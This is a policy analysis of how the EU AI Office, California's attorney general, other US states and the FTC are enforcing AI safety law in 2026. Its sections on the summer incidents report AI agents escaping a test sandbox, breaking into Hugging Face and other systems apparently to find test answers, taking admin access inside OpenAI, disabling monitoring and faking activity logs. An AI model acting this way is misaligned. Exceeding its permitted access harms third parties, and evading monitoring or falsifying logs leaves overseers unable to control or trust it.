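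Article 101 adds fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Under the €15 million alternative, a smaller developer with a turnover of €100 million could owe 15 percent of it.

Accounts differ on the penalty for withholding information. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for developers that ignore information requests or deny access. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports the full 3 percent or €15 million for those breaches, and the wording of Article 101 supports the higher figure. The higher limit makes sense as a deterrent, because under the lower one a developer might save money by hiding evidence of a serious breach.

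The Commission can also order a model off the market without a court's permission, and a challenge in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend the order. In principle, the Office could therefore act while a model is still in use, which would remove much of the advantage that long American court cases give developers.

### About forty people to supervise the leading developers

Only a minority of the AI Office's staff supervise the most dangerous models. Before the Office's powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that more than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

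Journalists' counts are slightly lower. tportal, drawing on Politico, gives 37 officials in the unit, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That number is so close to the unit's existing size that AP may have been counting the same people, so it would be unsafe to add the figures and conclude that almost 80 people now do this work.

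If there are ten leading developers, 40 people would mean four per developer, about five times the ratio in California's request for eight posts. Unlike California's lawyers and analysts, many of them could also judge a cyberattack test. But they also have duties besides investigation, and a single evaluation of a frontier model could occupy several specialists for weeks. Some experts want a much larger office. Christoph writes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports an estimate that the most powerful models alone will require more than 150.

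The AI Office has had difficulty hiring for years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) found job postings offering $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Applicants had to be EU citizens, informal pressure to balance nationalities narrowed the choice further, and some people took other jobs during the months-long wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct background in AI safety.

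The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement powers, found it easier to recruit. Transformer reports that the institute had about 250 people in August 2025, some 90 of them technical staff. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could also pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

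The Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from scientific advisers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise. These environments would make the Office less dependent on developers' own results. Until they are ready, an evaluation under Article 92 will probably rely on equipment and access that the developer provides.

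### The first requests and the value of cooperating

Within a month of gaining its new powers, the Office used them to send formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26, 2026. The questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests covered copyright and training data.

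The number of companies that received requests is unclear. Euractiv and Mondaq both report more than 30 copyright requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen counts about 10 for security and about 20 for copyright, with Chinese companies among the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports more than 30 companies without dividing them by subject, so the figure of more than 30 may cover security and copyright together.

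Safety requests allowed broad enforcement with little effort. About ten could reach nearly every leading developer, and the Commission could ask them all the same questions. But a developer that had skipped a test could still give a polished description of its testing program, so someone would have to check it. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which should at least make the answers easier to compare.

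The letters were gentler than a subpoena. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that developers have a legal duty to answer, but that if they didn't, the Commission would send a second request, and only then would they risk a fine. The Office therefore gave companies a chance to cooperate before threatening them, in line with Ayres and Braithwaite's recommendation that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to punishment.

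The voluntary code of practice was meant to influence which developers the Office examines. The code shows developers one way to meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral have signed it, but Meta refused. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines offer signatories "increased trust", while other developers can expect more requests and have to give more detail. This could help a small office, which can spend less time on developers that follow a method it already understands.

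In the first round, cooperating with the Office seems to have mattered more than being a signatory. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the request because the Office had been in close dialogue with them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, received requests.

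Exempting cooperative companies saves effort, but it can also reward good relations with officials rather than compliance. A developer that meets officials every month may not have run every test it promised. The Office could limit this risk by occasionally asking a trusted developer for complete test records without warning.

### Agents that escaped before release

The Office's first hard case was the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models attacked other organizations' computers during tests. Euronext reported that the two companies had privately told the Commission before the incidents became public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a small-business association complained of Europe's "silence" after the first attack, while a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue"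 with providers.

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

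Virkkunen admitted that the incident reports had not given the Commission a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A heavier fine may persuade a company to report an incident it knows about, but it helps with unnoticed incidents only if it also makes the company monitor its agents better.

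A formal investigation may come next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December 2026 but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says the replies arrived on November 24. As of early December, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine under the Act's rules for models.

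The Commission may first have to decide whether the Act covers the incidents, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and the agents escaped during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing a New York Times report, calls this a murky area for enforcement. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question.

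According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is reasonable because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. It would be strongest for a model already on sale in the EU. Stan reports that the models that broke out included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was on the European market in July, OpenAI could hardly call it an unreleased research project. The exemption would be a much better defense for a model that had never been released.

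Losing on this point would do more damage than losing one fine, because if the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could run dangerous experiments for months and the Office would have no power to intervene. The July attack shows that outsiders can be harmed at that stage.

### One enforcer and the pressure on it

Central supervision fixes several faults of the GDPR system. A developer gains no regulatory advantage from choosing Dublin over Berlin, because the same office in Brussels will supervise its models. Developers get one interpretation of their duties, and no national authority has to wait for another to finish a draft decision. Central supervision also makes better use of scarce experts. If the Commission struggles to hire 40 specialists, 27 national authorities would have little chance of each building a comparable team.

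The Office is less certain to be faster. The Commission also directly enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, within months of the law starting to apply to large platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. That is quicker than the 33 months for WhatsApp, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years, so the Office's power to order measures before a case ends will matter more than its fines.

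Centralization also moves some of the old coordination problem inside the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so the Digital Services Act applies to it alongside the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarizes in his October newsletter, wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments. Although both teams work for the Commission, a developer could still answer similar questions twice and give each team only part of the relevant information.

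Political pressure is the larger weakness. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Etailment reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission is seeking an international agreement on AI safety that includes the United States, so it may have to investigate American companies while asking their government for concessions.

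Some of the pressure is for stronger enforcement. Axel Voss, a German lawmaker from the same political group as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to be ready to use every available power, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to check developers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

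Publicity could also distort the Office's choices. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Dagens PS that the Office should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. Her warning is persuasive about how the Office finds cases, since the two developers facing follow-up questions are the ones whose incidents became famous. But the Office has 40 people, and AI agents are already breaking into other companies, so starting with those risks is easy to defend, provided the Office also examines some developers that have not been in the news.

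If the Commission decides not to act, few others can act in its place. National data protection authorities can still use the GDPR against AI companies, but only over personal data. The scientific panel can issue an alert and national authorities can ask for action, but neither can force the Commission to investigate a model. Outsiders can rarely persuade the EU's courts to order an investigation. Other authorities could object to Ireland's low fine in the WhatsApp case, but none has a similar right if a developer persuades the Commission to accept weak commitments and close a case.

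## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the summer's cyberattacks while the European Commission was still asking the company questions about them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has filed over the attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta is relying on general laws much older than frontier AI, and much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures.

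### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from launching cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

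Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The state alleges that other agents attacked databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health data. One group gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. At least one incident came before the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK reports that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

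Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the total sound worse than the evidence so far shows. IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control during tests, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta said he had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He announced a formal investigation in early September. The Los Angeles Times says the state issued an investigative subpoena in September, while IBTimes UK says October, so it probably went out around the end of September. The state refers to "subpoenas" in its complaint, so there was more than one.

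Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, about seven weeks after that subpoena and four months after the attack. That is fast for an office that expects an illegal gambling case to take three years, but the slower work of proving the case remains. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning its lawyers believe them but have yet to prove them.

The case had made little progress by the end of November. Bonta's November 22 newsletter mentioned only the filing, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, and IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on either claim. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response was not due until mid-December at the earliest. The company can first ask the judge to dismiss the case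 by arguing that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, broke no law.

### What the state has to prove

The complaint's caption lists two legal bases, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. A business practice violates the Unfair Competition Law if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI may answer that its statements described general aims and did not guarantee that every test would be secure. Lawyers can do much of the work on this claim by comparing published statements with events.

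Proving an unfair practice takes more technical skill. Courts often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and testing whether a model can hack is plainly useful because it helps developers learn about their models' dangers. The state therefore has to show that OpenAI could have run the tests with much better containment. Engineers will have to explain what that containment would have looked like and whether OpenAI could have built it at the time.

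An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. IBTimes UK reports that the state accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. A person who intentionally entered systems this way could face criminal charges, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state's lawyers refer to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company itself had carried it out. Whether a court accepts that description may matter to every developer of AI agents.

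A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. Governments have since sued makers of lead paint and opioids for public nuisance, with mixed results. According to Reuters, the state argues that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services.

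The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the fraud claim. The best-known attack hit one company, and other alleged victims are foreign governments. To show that a "considerable number" of Californians are affected, the state has to rely heavily on risk, arguing that anything connected to the internet could be affected if OpenAI loses control again. A judge may accept that a serious, repeated risk to everyone is enough, or may worry that the same reasoning would make any careless software company a public nuisance.

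### What the state could win

Under the nuisance claim, the state can seek abatement, an order to remove the danger, but not a penalty per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law claim, it can seek an injunction, repayment of money or property gained through the challenged practice, and civil penalties. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 others it has not yet identified.

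The total depends on how the judge counts violations, so the table shows $2,500 multiplied by two defendants and by each of three counts a court could conceivably use. The last count, the number of automated actions in the attack, comes from KQED.

| What counts as one violation | Approximate number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
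| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $85 million |

If each loss of control counted as one violation, the total penalty would be less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. The state has a strong reason to pursue the fraud claim because a judge could count violations by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and OpenAI has many users in California.

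Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the conduct, but those profits will be hard to identify because safety tests don't earn money. The state would probably have to argue that careless testing brought a product to market sooner, then estimate how much OpenAI earned in the extra weeks.

The injunction matters most for safety. Engadget reports that it would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI can reply that it has already made changes, including stronger safeguards and a system for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The state's best answer is that the problems continued. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

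A good order would be difficult to write, because an instruction to "test safely" is too vague to enforce and a list of technical controls could be out of date within a year. Bonta avoided this problem in September 2025 by letting OpenAI decide how to make ChatGPT safer for children. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). A judge can't do that, because OpenAI has to know what would put it in contempt. One solution is an independent expert, paid by OpenAI, who reports to the court and can recommend changes to the order.

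### Why Bonta may have relied on general law

The caption does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a role in the case because a breach of it could be an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta nonetheless led with older statutes, and we can only infer his reasons.

The incident may not have triggered SB 53's duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. KQED gives two reasons: nobody suffered the kind of harm the law covers, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

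The second explanation can be challenged. SB 53's rule on deceptive models exempts only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But Bonta would have had to prove that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have pointed out that the office in charge of incident reports had said no report was due.

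Bonta might have had a better case under SB 53 over OpenAI's safety framework. The state alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if those policies are in the published framework, breaking them could violate SB 53. But SB 53 provides only for a capped fine, and Bonta probably preferred general law mainly because he could seek an injunction under it.

General law also covers more statements. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and the framework, so a misleading promise about an ordinary test environment might fall outside that ban but still violate the Unfair Competition Law.

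Bonta had announced this approach long before the attack. He told The San Francisco Standard that "all consumer protection laws apply" to AI, as do antitrust and criminal law. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He may be right, but the bill was vetoed, so no court ever interpreted it.

General law gives developers little warning of what it requires. SB 53 specifies which documents a company must publish and when, whereas developers can't learn from the nuisance statute how to isolate a test environment. If Bonta wins, other developers will learn that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but they may not learn which precautions would have been enough.

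### What remains of the 2025 restructuring

Bonta had unusual power over OpenAI before the attack. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. It has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so when it wanted to become a for-profit company, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could have delayed or possibly stopped the change.

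They used this power to raise safety concerns. In September 2025, after a murder-suicide and a teenager's suicide that relatives or news reports linked to ChatGPT, they met with OpenAI's senior lawyers and wrote that the company was not where it needed to be on safety. OpenAI announced parental controls the same week. The threat to the restructuring may have contributed to that decision, but the teenager's parents had also just sued.

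Bonta later cleared the restructuring in return for a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks. If he can enforce those commitments in court, he has a legal option against OpenAI that he lacks against its rivals. He could ask whether the committee reviewed the models in the July test, without having to persuade a judge that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. But the caption does not mention the agreement, and a breach would depend on its exact terms. For instance, a duty to review models before release might not cover a model still under test.

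The bargaining power was temporary, because an attorney general can threaten to block a restructuring only until it goes through. After that, he can enforce the promises he obtained, but he can't easily demand new ones.

### A breach that announced itself

California didn't have to find the breach itself, which is the hardest step in enforcing AI safety law. Hugging Face had announced the attack and OpenAI had accepted responsibility before Bonta opened his formal investigation, so his office didn't need engineers to search every developer's test logs for problems.

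Even so, one case uses a lot of staff. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. His department requested the same number of people, including analysts and secretaries, for all its work on SB 53. The lawyers may not work on the case full time, but the office could hardly run several suits of this size at once. It therefore makes sense to choose a breach that is serious and already well documented.

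Public information gave the office only part of what it needed. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although the company acknowledged irregular activity as early as May. The two nonprofits also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Encode's Nathan Calvin said this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", which is close to what the state has to prove.

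The subpoenas should have filled that gap. The state says OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. None of that would show what managers said to one another. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Both accounts could be partly true if the company answered some questions promptly and refused to answer the most sensitive ones.

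Bonta sued with an incomplete record rather than first asking a judge to enforce the subpoenas. A lawsuit gives his office another way to demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. His office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a public lawsuit makes that request more visible to OpenAI's staff. An office with few engineers may well learn more from one knowledgeable employee than from thousands of unexplained logs.

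This way of choosing cases is efficient, but it favors developers whose failures stay hidden. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had better controls, or they may have failed to notice or disclose similar escapes. Bonta's office would need its own technical staff to tell the difference.

### The objection that Bonta singled out OpenAI

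OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents also entered other organizations' systems, and Bonta has not sued them.

In September, Bonta said that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Possible reasons to start with OpenAI include the size of the Hugging Face attack, the number of times OpenAI lost control, the alleged warning signs and its disputed response to the subpoenas. A fair comparison would require the same information about its rivals, but nobody outside Anthropic or Meta knows how often those companies would say they had lost control if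 Bonta asked them the same question.

As a legal defense, the objection is weak. Enforcers can rarely sue everyone at once, and a driver can't escape a speeding ticket because others were driving just as fast. The objection could even help the state, because Bonta has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the danger. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that the attack was unforeseeable. The company would do better to argue that its precautions matched those of other careful developers, though that wouldn't settle the matter, since a whole industry can be careless.

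The objection is stronger as a criticism of policy. If a court made OpenAI spend an extra month securing each round of tests, OpenAI would lose time to competitors that face no such order and may be no safer. Other developers might improve their controls to avoid being sued next, but a developer that expects Bonta's staff to spend years on the OpenAI case might conclude that it is safe from a lawsuit for now. Bonta could reduce this problem by asking the other developers to show that they meet the terms of any order against OpenAI.

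### Suing a company over what it disclosed

OpenAI supplied some of the most damaging evidence against itself. It published reports on the attack, admitted that its agents could disable monitoring, and told Bonta's office about the more than 80 losses of control. On September 16, two months before the state sued, it also adopted a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

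Other developers may decide to disclose less. If a company finds that its agents spent an hour on a stranger's server and did no damage, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report. If the company publishes the incident anyway, the attorney general may ask how many others there were and put the answer in a press release, whereas if it says nothing, perhaps nobody will find out. The public could lose a lot of information, because voluntary disclosure is the main source on incidents that the law doesn't cover.

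Leniency is also risky. If disclosure guaranteed that the state would not sue, a developer could save money on containment, let its agents damage someone else's systems, and escape public penalties by publishing a frank account. Hugging Face would still have had to deal with the attack, and developers that had spent more on secure testing would have had no advantage over the one that hadn't.

OpenAI's disclosures also deserve only partial credit. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, although it might have delayed admitting its role. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to Mission Local, Reuters' own reporting revealed a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Suing over incidents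 like these should do little to discourage disclosure, because the company had little choice. Lawsuits are most likely to discourage companies from disclosing incidents that no victim would notice.

A reduced penalty would balance these concerns better than full punishment or none, in line with Kaplow and Shavell's argument about self-reporting. Since $2,500 is a maximum, the judge could set a low penalty for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly and a high one for misleading statements. Bonta's office could also publish a policy on how it treats companies that come forward. Without one, developers have to guess from a single case whose facts are in dispute. They have reason not to withhold information if OpenAI was punished for stonewalling, but they may conclude that cooperation doesn't help if OpenAI cooperated and was sued anyway.

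Compulsory reporting would reduce the problem, because a developer that stayed silent would be breaking the law. OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But it proposed to cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Under this proposal, a developer would not have to report agents that took over its own critical systems, as the state says one group did at OpenAI, and the public would still depend on the developer's willingness to disclose such incidents.

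## Other states, the federal government and the dispute over who may enforce

By early December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. California's suit concerns the Hugging Face break-in. The others mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children, but some also ask judges to restrict how OpenAI develops new models. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has spent a year trying to reduce the states' power over AI companies.

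### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed chats between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting.

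The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Attorney General James Uthmeier says OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could encourage self-harm and violence. He also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that Altman released one model without enough safety review.

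The trade practices law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation that a company knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive. That is four times what California is seeking per violation. Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, before any damages.

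State attorneys general can enforce the federal children's privacy law. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of breaking that law but expressly disclaims any federal claim, using the law only as a standard for what Florida law should treat as unfair. He probably does this to keep the case in state court in Highlands County, since a company can usually move a case with a federal claim into federal court.

Three of the six lawyers with contact details on the signature page work for a private firm, Keller Postman. States often pay such firms a share of what they recover. This lets an office take on a large case without hiring more staff, but it also gives the firm more reason to pursue money than an injunction that would make the product safer.

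On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. It would bar the company from developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier points out that AI executives have called for government controls and says they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast."

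The request fits the lawsuit poorly. A temporary injunction is meant to prevent harm while the court decides the claims in front of it, and the orders Uthmeier sought in June did not concern unreleased models. Three days before the request, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models, which makes the request look less urgent. Uthmeier's best answer is that OpenAI can end the pause at any time. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* explained at the time that the decision was up to the judge, and no ruling was publicly known by early December.

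### Nine more states and a shared list of harms

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). They rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and seek civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete data it took unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

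One of the states' demands in these suits is that OpenAI not build self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so an order in those words could amount to a ban on building them.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, under its own deceptive practices law. The announcement in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) lists mass shooters, suicides, humiliated professionals, lost critical thinking and addicted minors. Florida's June complaint has the same list in the same order, and both states blame OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", so Texas evidently borrowed much of its case from Florida.

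Copying another state's case takes little work, and it lets an office with no AI specialists sue a frontier developer. But a copied case adds little information. If Florida's lawyers overlooked a problem, the states that reuse their work will probably overlook it too.

None of these ten suits had produced a public ruling on OpenAI's liability by early December. New York was still investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026).

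Attorneys general reach more companies with letters than with lawsuits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that in December 2025, 42 of them demanded better chatbot testing from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several smaller firms. This was the mildest form of broad enforcement, since a letter takes almost no resources to send and doesn't compel anyone to comply. The states' later lawsuits against frontier developers over these harms targeted OpenAI.

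A second letter went to Congress in September 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) says 26 attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and international cooperation to pace AI development. They also asked Congress not to override state laws and to let state officials enforce any federal laws. Of the eleven states that have sued OpenAI, only Arizona and California signed. Congress had not passed a law in response by early December.

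### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the country. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Florida's courts use the same three-part test for unfairness, so the federal and state cases could overlap considerably.

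The unfairness test fits break-ins by AI agents fairly well, because people whose records sit on a hacked server never chose to deal with the developer. The FTC has used its authority against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. As in California's case, weighing the harm against the value of safety tests would be the difficult part.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later, on the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports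 that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency plans to question senior executives under oath. The FTC had announced no finding against either company by early December.

These demands could let the FTC compare developers, which the state suits can't easily do. If it asks several companies the same questions about containment, it can find out whether OpenAI, which complains that Bonta singled it out, was unusually careless.

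The FTC is limited in what it can do with the answers because it normally can't get a fine for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court. Florida, by contrast, can seek $10,000 per violation even for a first offense. A company dealing only with the FTC would therefore have less to fear from a first offense than it does now.

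The FTC also has limited staff. It had roughly 1,300 employees at the start of 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, planned to cut that to about 1,100. These employees handle mergers, fraud, privacy and advertising for the whole country, so far fewer must be available for frontier AI.

Ferguson's position is unclear. He has suggested that developers whose cybersecurity tests lead to hacks should be liable for the harm. But he sits on a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, seems aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. The president can also now dismiss him at will.

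### Attempts to stop the states

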